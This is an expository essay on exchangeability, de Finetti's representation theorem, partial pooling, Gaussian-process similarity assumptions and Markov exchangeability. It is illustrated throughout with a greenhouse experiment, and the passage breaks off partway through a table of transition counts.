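# Symmetry assumptions for learning from experiments that never exactly repeat

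## How one experiment becomes evidence about another

Learning from experiments means using the outcomes of some trials to predict the outcomes of others. No two trials are exactly alike, so anyone who does this assumes that some of the differences between them don't matter to the prediction. Under this symmetry assumption, swapping one trial for another doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers in statistics, causal inference and machine learning all rely on stronger or weaker versions of it, often without stating which.

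An agent runs a greenhouse and wants to find out which plant feeds work. In March it gives a seaweed feed to a young tomato plant in fresh compost, and the plant thrives. In May it gives the same feed to another tomato plant, this one grown from a different packet of seed, in used compost and stronger sunlight. By the end of the season it has recorded ten such experiments, and the plant thrived in eight of them. None can be repeated exactly, because the same plant, soil and weather will not occur again. Yet if the agent summarizes the results as "eight out of ten", it treats them as ten repetitions of one experiment, because it ignores everything about each plant except whether it thrived. The agent needs a reason to treat them this way before it can draw conclusions from the count.

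A trial is one occasion on which the agent takes an action and records the outcome. An intervention is an action that sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. For example, when the agent brings the potassium in a pot to a fixed level, the soil's history no longer determines how much potassium is available to the roots. A setting is the population, place, time or environment in which a group of trials takes place. Here it is one greenhouse in one season. For now, the agent uses a single feed, so the trials may differ in everything except the action.

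Two trials are independent if learning the outcome of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If all the trials also share the same probabilities of success and failure, they are independent and identically distributed, or IID. In *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025), Vovk describes this as a standard assumption of machine learning. But an agent that believes the trials are independent can't learn about one from the others. As Serafino points out in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem* (2016), the probability of success on trial eleven given the first ten outcomes is then the same as the probability without them. Statisticians who assume IID data can still learn from them because they suppose that the feed has a fixed but unknown success rate, and that the trials are independent given that rate. The usual estimate of the rate is 8/10.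 But the agent has only seen plants thrive or fail, never a success rate, so it still needs a justification for talking about a rate at all.

### From exchangeability to an unknown rate

Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than IID, and it concerns only outcomes. A set of trials is exchangeable, for a given agent, if reordering the trials leaves their joint probability unchanged. With yes/no outcomes, this means that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of successes are equally probable, so success-success-failure is as probable as failure-success-success. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) describes it as the judgment that the labels on the trials are uninformative. The agent need not think that its plants are alike. It may be quite sure that sunlight and seed matter a great deal, as long as it knows nothing that would make it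 expect success in one numbered trial more than in another. Where it does know such things, as in Bernardo's example of a drug given at several doses to men and women, exchangeability may hold only within groups of similar trials. A record that alternates strictly between success and failure also gives reason to think that the order matters, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes of coin tosses.

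The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti laid the foundations of the theory before 1931, while working at the central statistical institute in Rome, as Cifarelli and Regazzini recount in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (1996). His theorem for yes/no outcomes concerns a sequence of trials that could go on for ever and that is exchangeable however far it goes. For every such sequence there is exactly one distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 for which

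$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\mu(\theta).$$

The left side is the probability that the agent gives to one exact sequence of n outcomes with k successes. For a candidate success rate θ, the product θ^k(1−θ)^(n−k) is the probability that the sequence would have if the trials were independent and each succeeded with probability θ. The integral averages this product over the candidate rates, weighted by the distribution μ. The second half of the theorem is that, with probability 1, the proportion of successes approaches a limit as the trials continue, and μ is the agent's distribution for that limit.

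So an agent that judges its trials exchangeable has to bet exactly as if the feed had a fixed, unknown success rate and μ were its prior, or its opinion about that rate before any data. The agent need not believe that the rate is a property of the feed, because the rate follows from the symmetry.

A short proof by Heath and Sudderth, which *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) reproduces, shows where θ and μ come from. Suppose the agent learns how many trials succeeded in a run of N, where N is much larger than m. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those successes is equally likely, so the first m trials behave like m balls drawn without replacement from an urn with one ball for each of the N trials. Putting each ball back after drawing it would change the probability of any particular sequence by at most m(m−1)/(2N), which is small when N is large compared with m. As N grows, this difference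 disappears, the proportion of success balls in the urn becomes θ, and the agent's uncertainty about that proportion becomes μ.

### What ten trials teach

Suppose first that the agent starts from a uniform prior, with equal weight on every success rate between 0 and 1. The probability of one particular sequence with 8 successes in 10 trials is then ∫θ⁸(1−θ)²dθ = 1/495, and the probability of that sequence followed by another success is ∫θ⁹(1−θ)²dθ = 1/660. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next plant thrives, given the record, which is 495/660 = 9/12 = 0.75. In general, after r successes in m trials, the probability of another success is (r+1)/(m+2) under the uniform prior. This is Laplace's rule of succession. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces its history from the eighteenth century to de Finetti. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise and, after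 1,826,213 recorded mornings, offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise on the next.

Suppose the agent instead starts by treating all sequences of successes and failures as equally likely. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten outcomes and 2,048 of eleven, so the observed record has probability 1/1,024, the record plus another success has probability 1/2,048, and the predicted probability of another success is 0.5. The prediction stays at 0.5 however many trials the agent observes and whatever their outcomes. Carnap examined this assignment in *On Inductive Logic* and thought that Wittgenstein had proposed it. He considered an agent that has found some property in all of a hundred observed things and still gives the next thing a probability of one half of having it. Carnap called this the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

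Both assignments are exchangeable, but they treat different things as equally likely. The uniform prior gives each total from 0 to 10 successes probability 1/11, and the 45 ways of arranging eight successes split that 1/11 equally, which again gives 1/495 each. The other assignment gives every individual sequence the same probability. In de Finetti's formula, the second agent puts all the weight of μ on θ = 1/2. This agent is already certain of the rate, so the results can't change its estimate. Exchangeability therefore leads to learning only if the agent's belief about the underlying rate covers more than one value. Carnap preferred the first assignment, but conceded that only its consequences could justify the choice.

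How the agent spreads its belief determines how fast it learns and what conclusions it can reach. With one convenient family of priors, which Huttegger discusses in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), the agent learns as though it had added some imaginary trials to the real ones. Laplace's rule corresponds to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The table gives the predicted chance that the next plant thrives when 80 per cent of the plants so far have thrived.

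| Belief about the success rate before any trial | After 10 trials | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| As if 50 successes and 50 failures had come before | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Either 0.5 or 0.8, at even odds | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third agent does well here only because 0.8 was on its list. If the plants went on thriving 65 per cent of the time, its probability would concentrate on one of its two rates, though both are wrong. Serafino overstates the case in writing that under exchangeability the observed frequency strongly guides the prediction whatever the observer's prior. An agent that rules out every rate above one half will never give the next plant better than even odds of thriving, however many have thrived before it.

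Even the uniform prior makes stronger assumptions than it seems to. If the agent had sorted its plants into three classes (thriving, surviving, dead) and treated every combination of totals as equally likely, the logician W. E. Johnson's extension of Laplace's rule would give a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69, that the next plant thrives, given the same eight thriving plants out of ten. The uniform prior also makes general laws hard to confirm. After ten successes in ten trials, the probability that all of the first thousand plants will thrive is 11/1,001, about one per cent, and for an endless sequence it is zero. Zabell explains that a uniform prior gives no weight to the rate being exactly 1, and that no amount of data can raise a probability from zero. In 1919, Jeffreys and Wrinch proposed giving the extreme values positive prior probability. An agent that starts with a 10 per cent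 belief that the feed never fails, and spreads the rest evenly over the other rates, holds that belief at 55 per cent after ten successes in ten trials.

### Sequences that come to an end

Greenhouse trials eventually stop, and de Finetti's exact theorem can fail when the number of trials is finite. If an urn holds one red and one black ball and both are drawn without replacement, red then black is as probable as black then red, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no weighting of success rates reproduces them. De Finetti's formula would have to put all the weight on a rate of 0 for red, because two reds never occur, and also all the weight on a rate of 1, because two blacks never occur. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) attributes the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

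The problem is that the pair cannot be extended to a longer exchangeable sequence. In an exchangeable sequence every two trials stand in the same relation, so a third draw would have to differ in colour from both the first and the second. Those two already differ from each other, and there are only two colours. Larger urns show the same effect more mildly. With five red and five black balls, the chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 on the second if the first was red, so each success makes the next less likely. A mixture of success rates can never have this effect, because a success always shifts weight towards higher rates or leaves the weights unchanged. The longer an exchangeable sequence is, the less negative dependence it allows. Among n trials, the correlation between any two cannot fall below −1/(n−1), which approaches zero as n grows.

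Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that a finite sequence nearly obeys de Finetti's theorem if it is a small part of a longer exchangeable one. If an agent looks at k of n exchangeable trials, each with c possible outcomes, the distance between its probabilities for the k trials and the nearest mixture of IID sequences is at most 2ck/n, or 4k/n for yes/no outcomes. Distance here means twice the largest gap in the probability of any event. For ten plants out of an exchangeable thousand, the bound is 0.04, so treating them as IID given an unknown rate misstates the probability of any event by at most 0.02. For ten plants out of forty, the bound allows an error of 0.5, which is too large to be much help. No general bound can shrink faster than in proportion to k/n, because for an urn half red and half black, the gap between drawing with and without replacement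 grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates this result.

An agent with a finite future can still learn. Zabell gives the exact finite version of the theorem, in which urns take the place of rates. An exchangeable agent facing n trials must bet as if someone had picked an urn of n balls at random, with the agent's own probabilities for each composition, and then drawn out all the balls one by one. If all compositions are equally likely, the predicted probability of another success after 8 successes in 10 trials is again 9/12, whatever the size of the urn. The Swiss mathematicians Prevost and L'Huilier found this in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad rediscovered it in 1918.

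De Finetti also gave a rule that covers every exchangeable case, finite or not. After r successes and s failures, the odds that the next trial succeeds are

$$(r+1)\,P(r+1 \text{ successes in } r+s+1 \text{ trials}) \;:\; (s+1)\,P(r \text{ successes in } r+s+1 \text{ trials}),$$

where both probabilities are the ones that the agent held before the first trial. After 8 successes and 2 failures the multipliers are 9 and 3. An agent that thought 9 and 8 successes in eleven equally likely gets odds of 9 to 3, which is Laplace's 0.75. For the agent to whom all sequences are equally likely, the prior probabilities are 55/2,048 and 165/2,048, and the odds come to 495 to 495. If the agent knows that its crate of eleven seedlings holds exactly eight healthy ones, the first term is zero and the last plant is sure to fail. Exchangeability by itself is compatible with learning from success, ignoring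 it, or expecting it to run out.

When outcomes can take more than two values, the gap between exchangeability and IID can be enormous. Vovk's example is a sequence of N different whole numbers from 1 to N, such as the ranks the agent records when it orders seven plants by height. Such a sequence is certain under a suitable exchangeable distribution. For seven plants, its probability under any IID distribution is at most 7!/7⁷, about 0.6 per cent, so a test at the 1 per cent level would reject IID but not exchangeability. Vovk shows that for infinite sequences, no statistical test can reject one without rejecting the other.

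Vovk adds that exchangeability is easy to achieve in practice, since anyone can shuffle the data. Shuffling works for the entries already in the notebook, but it doesn't include the plant that the agent is about to feed. Whether that plant belongs with the others remains a matter of judgment.

### How far this answers Hume

David Hume raised the general difficulty in 1739. Henderson reconstructs it as a dilemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Induction*. Inferences from observed to unobserved cases appear to rest on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because we must already assume the principle to argue from past experience to future cases.

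Henderson notes that exchangeability is a natural way to make Hume's principle precise. Zabell goes much further, calling de Finetti's result a solution and a profound achievement. Zabell argues that an agent that judges past and future trials exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to be close to past ones once there are enough past trials, essentially whatever its prior. A critic would then have to object to the idea of degrees of belief or to the vagueness of Hume's question.

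A follower of Hume can object more simply by declining to judge the eleventh plant exchangeable with the first ten, which is consistent with the theorem. It is also consistent to accept exchangeability and be certain that the rate is one half, so the "essentially" in Zabell's argument depends on a second judgment that the agent has to supply. On Huttegger's more careful reading, de Finetti's view gives an inductive rule only a relative justification. An agent that makes the symmetry judgment and then refuses to follow the rule contradicts itself, but no argument compels it to make the judgment. Henderson reports a similar position from the philosopher Colin Howson, who holds that inductive reasoning is sound in the way that logic is, given suitable premises, and that the premises have to come from elsewhere.

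In his early work, Carnap treated symmetry as a requirement of reason, on the grounds that inductive logic should not discriminate between individuals any more than deductive logic does. De Finetti held that a judgment of symmetry presupposes knowledge of the situation, and the greenhouse example seems to support him. An agent that has never checked whether the greenhouse's heating is slowly failing has no reason to think that the order of the trials matters, but it also has no reason to think that the order is irrelevant, which is what exchangeability assumes.

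The theorem does make the dispute easier to work through. Hume's principle leaves open in what respect the future should resemble the past, but anyone who claims exchangeability has to specify which trials the claim covers and which outcomes count. An agent unsure whether last spring's record applies to this spring's tomatoes can then ask whether the heating, the compost or the seed gives it reason to bet differently on the eleventh plant than it would have on the first.

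## From similar trials to actions never tried

An agent that has reason to bet differently on the eleventh plant can still use what it learned from the first ten. De Finetti discussed this case in 1938, using a pair of coins as his example. If the coins look exactly alike, one may judge all the tosses exchangeable. If they look completely different, the tosses form two unrelated sequences. If they look almost alike, tosses of one coin still influence the probabilities for the other, but in a "less direct" way, as translated in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024). *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Rebaudo, Lin and Müller, 2021) quotes his remark that exchangeability is only a limiting case, in which the analogy between trials is "in a certain sense, absolute".

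De Finetti called the intermediate case partial exchangeability. The agent sorts its trials into groups, such as one group per greenhouse. Reordering the trials within a group leaves their joint probability unchanged, but swapping trials between groups may change it. De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. If each group could go on for ever, and group j has k_j successes in n_j trials, then

$$P(\text{record}) = \int \prod_{j=1}^{M} \theta_j^{k_j}(1-\theta_j)^{n_j-k_j}\, d\mu(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M).$$

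Each group now has its own success rate θ_j, and μ is the agent's joint distribution over all M rates. Given the rates, all the trials are independent, so results from one greenhouse can be evidence about another only through μ.

*Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) lists four forms that μ might take for two groups, such as men and women on a job-training course. The two groups' rates may be independent, in which case results from one group are not evidence about the other. One rate may be certain to exceed the other. The rates may have some probability of being equal. Or the rates may themselves be exchangeable, which leads to the hierarchical model described below.

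Equal rates are the easiest possibility to work through. Suppose the agent gives even odds to two hypotheses about greenhouses A and B: either they share one success rate, or their rates are independent. Under both hypotheses, its prior over each rate is uniform. After eight plants out of ten thrive in A, the first plant in B has a 0.75 chance of thriving if the rate is shared and 0.5 if it isn't, so the agent's prediction is 0.625. The agent can learn how far to trust the analogy between the greenhouses, but only with results from both. If eight out of ten plants thrive in B too, the probability of a shared rate rises to 71 per cent. If only two do, it falls to 6 per cent, and the agent gives the next plant in B a 0.26 chance of thriving.

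Analogy can also work in reverse, with a high result in one group lowering the prediction for another. *Nonparametric priors with full-range borrowing of information* (2023) covers this case, in which the agent expects the groups' responses to be dissimilar. For example, a feed that makes soil more acidic might help plants in chalky soil for the same reason that it harms them in peat.

In most models, other groups influence predictions about a group less as that group's own record grows. *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes this pattern for the correlation between two groups' rates. Until that influence fades, Fortini and Petrone show that a prediction using every group has an expected squared error no larger than one using only the group's own trials. The expectation is the agent's own, so the reliability of this guarantee depends on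 μ.

### Building the hierarchical model

Suppose the agent now weighs the fruit and wants to know how many extra kilograms per plant the feed produces in each of several greenhouses. It can build its model in three steps.

1. The measured effect in greenhouse j, written ȳ_j, is the true effect θ_j plus error. The error has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, which shrinks as the agent tests more plants.
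2. The agent can't tell in advance which greenhouses will have the larger effects, so it judges the true effects exchangeable. It treats them as draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ.
3. The agent doesn't know m, so it gives m a prior too, usually a very flat one.

With s and τ known and every greenhouse measured equally precisely, the best estimate of one greenhouse's effect is

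$$\hat\theta_j = w\,\bar y_j + (1-w)\,\bar y, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where ȳ is the average over all the greenhouses. This is the formula with which Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, introduce their method, and statisticians call the result partial pooling. Suppose τ is 0.2 kg, the average measured effect is 0.5 kg and one greenhouse shows 0.9 kg. If its measurement error s is 0.4, the weight w on its own result is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.58 kg. If s is 0.2, the estimate is 0.70, and if s is 0.1, it is 0.82. With τ at zero the agent would pool everything and estimate 0.5 for every greenhouse. With a very large τ it would leave each result as measured.

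The agent can estimate τ from the data, because if the true effects differ, the measured effects vary more than error alone would explain. When the greenhouses have little in common, the estimate of τ therefore tends to be large, and the agent pools very little.

Lindley and Smith also defend the method to statisticians who reject priors. Averaged over the groups, partial pooling has a smaller squared error than the raw results whenever the variance of the true effects in those groups is below 2τ² + s². If the effects do come from the assumed normal distribution, the chance that this condition holds is at least 89 per cent with four groups and approaches certainty as the number of groups grows. The estimate for a single group can still get worse, as it does if the feed really adds 0.9 kg in one greenhouse and the agent pulls that estimate down to 0.70.

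### Predicting a new setting

The same model predicts what the feed will do in a greenhouse where the agent has never used it. The best prediction is the average effect so far, and it can be wrong for two reasons. The average of k greenhouses differs from m, with variance τ²/k even if the agent has measured each one perfectly. The new greenhouse also differs from m, with variance τ². The standard deviation of the prediction error is therefore

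$$\tau\sqrt{1+1/k}.$$

The table gives the results in kilograms for τ = 0.2.

| Greenhouses, each perfectly measured | Error in the average effect m | Error for a new greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Testing more greenhouses can't bring the error for a new one below 0.2 kg, because the true effect varies that much from one greenhouse to another. Testing more plants in the same greenhouse helps even less. Suppose the agent has 100 plants, and a single plant's measured effect varies around its greenhouse's true effect with a standard deviation of 0.6 kg. The error for a new greenhouse is 0.29 kg if all 100 plants are in one greenhouse, and 0.22 kg if they are split evenly among ten.

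People who combine clinical trials face the same problem, and often report only the error in the average. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) illustrates the danger with two sets of results. One comes from eight real trials of human albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, with no detectable variation between trials. The other comes from 80 invented trials whose results vary widely, but whose average effect and standard error were made to match those of the real set exactly. A doctor who saw only those two numbers couldn't tell a consistent treatment from one that helps in some hospitals and harms in others.

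The figures in the table are also for an agent that knows τ. An agent with one greenhouse has no information about τ, however many plants it tests there. With three perfectly measured greenhouses and τ estimated from their spread, a 95 per cent interval for a fourth must extend 4.3 estimated standard errors either side of the average, compared with the usual 1.96. A prior for τ can narrow the interval, but Higgins and colleagues warn that the choice of prior can change the results substantially. Replication projects, which run one experiment at many sites, directly measure the variation between sites.

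### Kempthorne's objection

Lindley and Smith warned that their estimates apply only where exchangeability is "practically realistic". In the published discussion of their paper, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether exchangeability was ever realistic. He pointed out that school records show that schools differ widely and that students from different social and ethnic backgrounds perform differently on tests. If we know the schools differ, how can we treat them as interchangeable?

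Part of the objection rests on a misunderstanding, because exchangeable effects can differ, just as exchangeable plants can. The model above gives the effects a spread τ because they do differ. Researchers seldom pick settings at random, but Higgins and colleagues point out that judging effects exchangeable doesn't require them to.

Kempthorne is right, though, about differences whose direction the agent can predict. If it knows that greenhouse 3 gets twice as much light as the others and that the feed works better in strong light, it should expect a larger effect there, and a prior that ignores the label is wrong. The usual reply is to put the measured difference into the model:

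$$\theta_j = a + b\,z_j + u_j.$$

Here z_j is the hours of light in greenhouse j, b is the extra effect per hour, and u_j is whatever light doesn't explain. The agent now needs only the leftovers u_j to be exchangeable. If light accounts for three quarters of the variance between greenhouses, the standard deviation of the leftovers is 0.1, and the lowest possible error for a new greenhouse falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If trials differ in kind, the agent can use separate groups. Lindley and Smith give the example of a field trial in which some crop varieties are controls and others are experimental. They suggest assuming exchangeability within each group.

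This reply answers Kempthorne only as far as the agent has measured the relevant differences and has enough settings to estimate their effects. Ten greenhouses are enough to estimate one or two slopes like b, but not ten. Higgins and colleagues note that choosing which characteristics to include is hard in both practice and theory. The agent must still judge the leftovers alike, and it may know things about them that it can't put into numbers, such as that one greenhouse flooded in April.

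### Actions without a record

So far the groups have been places, but they can also be actions. The agent has used the feed at 1, 2 and 4 millilitres per litre of water and is now considering 3, a dose it has never tried. De Finetti wrote that when the types of trial form a continuous range, as doses do, a prediction will typically concern a new type, and all the information about it will be indirect.

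If the agent's beliefs about different doses are independent, it learns nothing about one dose from trying another. Testing 2 ml on a million plants and 4 ml on another million would not change its beliefs about 3 ml. Treating the doses as exchangeable helps somewhat, because the agent then learns how well doses work on average. But it would predict the same result for every untried dose, so 3 ml and 300 ml would look equally promising. To do better, it needs to assume that some actions are more alike than others.

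One way is to use a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, here the function f that gives the average result of each dose. Under it, the values of f at any finite set of doses have a joint normal distribution. The agent has to specify how strongly the values at any two doses are correlated, and it does so with a covariance function, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe as the definition of nearness or similarity in such a model. The most widely used one is the squared exponential,

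$$\rho(r) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where r is the distance between two actions and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly similarity dies away. Suppose the agent starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every dose, in suitable units. If it learns without error that f equals y at one dose, then at distance r it should predict ρy, with a standard deviation of √(1−ρ²). Close to the tested dose, the prediction is nearly y and nearly certain. Far away, it returns to the prior.

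The symmetry behind this is called stationarity. Shifting every dose by the same amount leaves the joint probability of the results unchanged, so the results at 1 ml and 2 ml are related in the same way as those at 10 ml and 11 ml. When actions have several dimensions and only distance matters, the covariance function is also isotropic, meaning that rotating or reflecting all the actions together leaves the joint probability unchanged too. Unlike exchangeability, which allows any relabelling of the actions, these symmetries allow only relabellings that preserve the distances between them.

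The agent has to choose what counts as the same distance. If doubling the dose matters more than adding a millilitre, the agent should measure distance on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 10 to 20. If it varies both dose and temperature, it has to decide how many degrees equal one millilitre. If the feed becomes poisonous above some threshold, no constant length scale is right both above and below the threshold.

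### When the similarity function is wrong

Suppose the agent assumes a length scale of 1.5 and wants to predict the result of a dose one unit away from the only dose it has tested. The assumed correlation is exp(−1/4.5) = 0.80, so it claims an error of √(1−0.64) = 0.60. But suppose the true length scale is 0.5, so that the true correlation is exp(−2) = 0.14. Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche (2018), in *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models*, give the general formula for the actual squared error. With a single error-free observation and a prior variance of 1, it reduces to

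$$1 - 2\,\rho_{\text{assumed}}\,\rho_{\text{true}} + \rho_{\text{assumed}}^2 = 1 - 0.22 + 0.64 = 1.42.$$

The actual error is the square root, 1.19, which is twice what the agent claims. The agent would have had a smaller error, 1, if it had ignored its data and kept to the prior. Its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value only about 67 per cent of the time.

| Assumed length scale | True length scale | Claimed error | Actual error |
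|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An agent that assumes too little similarity wastes evidence, ending up with an error of 0.90 where 0.60 was possible, but it doesn't overstate its confidence. An agent that assumes too much similarity is wrong and overconfident. By the formula, using the observation reduces error only if the assumed correlation is less than twice the true one. If the assumed correlation is 0.80, the true one must be above 0.40, which requires a true length scale above about 0.74.

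Too short a length scale can also make the fit visibly worse even with more data. *ALABI* (2026) compares two fits to the same training points. The fitted curves were smooth and well constrained when length scales from 0.1 to 10 were allowed. When the allowed range was 0.0001 to 0.01, the curves oscillated wildly between the points, the uncertainty bands were much wider, and the average prediction strayed from the true function.

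The agent can estimate the length scale by choosing the value that makes its results most probable. Repeated trials of a single dose don't help with this, just as a single greenhouse provides no information about τ. Beckers and colleagues point out that even with many doses, the search may settle on a value that is only locally the best, and no standard method guarantees that the fitted covariance function matches the process behind the data.

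The shape of the function matters too. The squared exponential assumes that f is extremely smooth, and Rasmussen and Williams report the statistician Michael Stein's view that this is unrealistic for many physical processes. With the same length scale of 1.5, a rougher alternative, exp(−r/ℓ), gives a correlation of only 0.51 at distance 1 and a claimed error of 0.86. Two agents could therefore agree on the length scale and still differ considerably in how uncertain they are.

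### Curves and combinations

A dose–response curve links actions more strongly. The agent assumes that the average result is g(z; b), where z is the dose, g is a known formula and b stands for a few unknown numbers. A trial at any dose is then evidence about b, and so about every other dose. Suppose that error-free tests show gains of 0.2 kg at 1 ml and 0.4 kg at 2 ml. An agent that is sure the relation is a straight line predicts a gain of 2 kg at 10 ml, with zero predicted error. At that dose, the Gaussian process with length scale 1.5 returns to its prior, which has an error of 1. If the formula is right, the curve lets the agent learn about doses far outside its experience, but if the feed burns roots at 5 ml, the agent will kill plants before it learns that the formula is wrong.

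Weaker assumptions lie between these two. The agent may be sure only that, within some range, more feed is never worse. The result at 3 ml must then lie somewhere between the results at 2 and 4 ml. Lindley and Smith mention ordered treatments of this kind as a case where an exchangeable prior is unsuitable.

An action can also be a combination of choices, such as one of five feeds with one of four watering schedules. The agent may have tried only some of the 20 combinations. In the standard model for two factors, the average result is a baseline plus one effect for the feed and one for the schedule. If switching from feed 1 to feed 2 adds 0.3 kg under schedule 1, and switching from schedule 1 to schedule 2 adds 0.2 kg with feed 1, the agent predicts that the untried combination of feed 2 and schedule 2 would add 0.5 kg. The model has eight free numbers (a baseline, four differences between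 feeds and three between schedules), so eight well-chosen combinations are enough to predict the other twelve, apart from measurement error.

Rebaudo and colleagues discuss separate exchangeability, the symmetry that suits such tables. Reordering the feeds or the schedules leaves the joint probability unchanged, but each feed keeps its identity across all the schedules. An agent that grouped its trials by schedule and treated them as exchangeable within each group would ignore that the same feed appears in every group. Separate exchangeability doesn't imply that effects add up. By a theorem of Aldous and Hoover, each result in a large enough table behaves like some function of four random quantities: one common to the whole table, one for the feed, one for the schedule, and one for that combination alone. The function can take any form, so a feed that helps in wet soil and burns roots in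 dry soil is consistent with the symmetry but makes the additive prediction wrong. Additivity is a further assumption, and the agent needs evidence for it from combinations it has tried.

### Analogy in inductive logic

Philosophers working in Carnap's tradition have tried to build analogy into the rule for predicting the next outcome. In Carnap's own rule, as in W. E. Johnson's before it, the predicted probability of an outcome depends only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of trials, so merely similar results can't count in its favour. Huttegger reviews several attempts to relax this restriction. Brian Skyrms kept exchangeability but mixed several Carnapian rules, so that when a wheel of fortune stops at one number, the probability of neighbouring numbers also rises. This influence is temporary, because under exchangeability the observed frequencies eventually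 outweigh it. Under partial exchangeability, the influence of analogies between types of trial is also temporary.

Other logicians, including Theo Kuipers and Ilkka Niiniluoto, made the influence last by adding counts of similar outcomes to the formula. Huttegger objects that nobody knows which symmetry, if any, justifies their rules, and proposes one with a known justification. For a trial of type 1, the probability of a given outcome is

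$$P = \frac{k_1 + c + \beta k_2}{T_1 + C + \beta T_2},$$

where k_1 of the T_1 trials of type 1 and k_2 of the T_2 trials of type 2 had that outcome. The agent also counts C imaginary trials of type 1, c of them with that outcome. The number β sets how much a trial of type 2 counts as evidence about type 1. Suppose the agent classes plants as thriving, surviving or dead, counts one imaginary trial for each outcome, sets β to 0.5, and has seen eight plants out of ten thrive on seaweed feed. For an untried kelp feed it predicts a probability of 5/8, or about 0.63, that a plant will thrive. Without the analogy it would have said one third.

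The rule follows from a weakened form of partial exchangeability, along with some further conditions. Swapping two consecutive outcomes of the same type must still preserve the probability. If a trial of the other type comes between them, the swap must preserve it only when that trial's outcome differs from both. But after 1,000 trials of each feed, with 800 plants thriving on seaweed and 300 on kelp, the rule still gives the next kelp plant a 0.47 probability of thriving, and more data at the same rates won't bring this down to the observed 0.30. Huttegger accepts this for cases where the types depend on each other throughout, perhaps through a shared cause such as the chemistry that osmium, platinum and rhodium have in common. For two feeds with separate, stable success rates, it is a mistake, and the agent does better with partial exchangeability, where the influence of analogy fades.

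The rule also requires that knowing which types of trial come later does not change the probability of the next outcome. Huttegger notes that this may fail when the types are medical treatments and someone chooses each one based on earlier results. The same problem arises for an agent that switches feeds whenever a plant dies, because knowing that it will use seaweed again tomorrow is evidence that today's plant survived.

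## Learning when the order of trials matters

Exchangeability and partial exchangeability both let the agent ignore the order of its trials, at least within a group. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025), objects that a rational agent should not have beliefs with either symmetry. Suppose the first 20 tosses of a coin come out HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Schwarz thinks the next toss is more likely to be heads than tails, because the coin may well go on alternating. The record THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT also contains ten heads, but could just as well continue either way. An exchangeable agent has to give both records the same probability and make the same prediction after each. With a uniform prior, it predicts heads with probability 11/22, or 0.5.

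Schwarz's own belief is a mixture of the hypotheses that the tosses come from a stable chance process, that they follow a fixed pattern, and that they form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each outcome depends on the outcome before it. Even a tiny weight on a pattern can change the prediction. Under the uniform prior, the alternating record has a probability of 1 in 3,879,876. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-million belief that the tosses strictly alternate, beginning with heads, and otherwise uses the uniform prior. After the 20 alternating tosses, it gives the pattern a probability of 80 per cent and predicts heads with probability 0.90. The irregular record rules the pattern out, so after it the agent predicts heads with probability 0.5.

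Schwarz concludes that such a mixture has no interesting symmetry and suggests a partial repair. The agent lists a finite number of patterns it takes seriously. If none of them holds, it can still believe in a fixed, unknown success rate, because each listed pattern had probability zero under the chance hypotheses. De Finetti's theorem then describes one part of the agent's belief, and the list describes the other. But the agent has to write the list before it sees the data, and it can never come to believe in a pattern it left out.

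### Counting transitions

Philosophers who follow de Finetti reply differently, by weakening the symmetry. Suppose the agent grows one tomato plant after another in the same pot, and a diseased plant may leave the soil infected for the next. The order of outcomes then matters, but perhaps only because each outcome depends on the plant immediately before. Markov exchangeability suits this case. It treats two records as equally probable if they start with the same outcome and contain the same number of transitions of each kind. The table shows three records of seven plants, where S is a success and F a failure.

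| Record | S to S | S to F | F to S | F to F | Predicted chance that the next plant thrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSFFSFS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| SFSSFFS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
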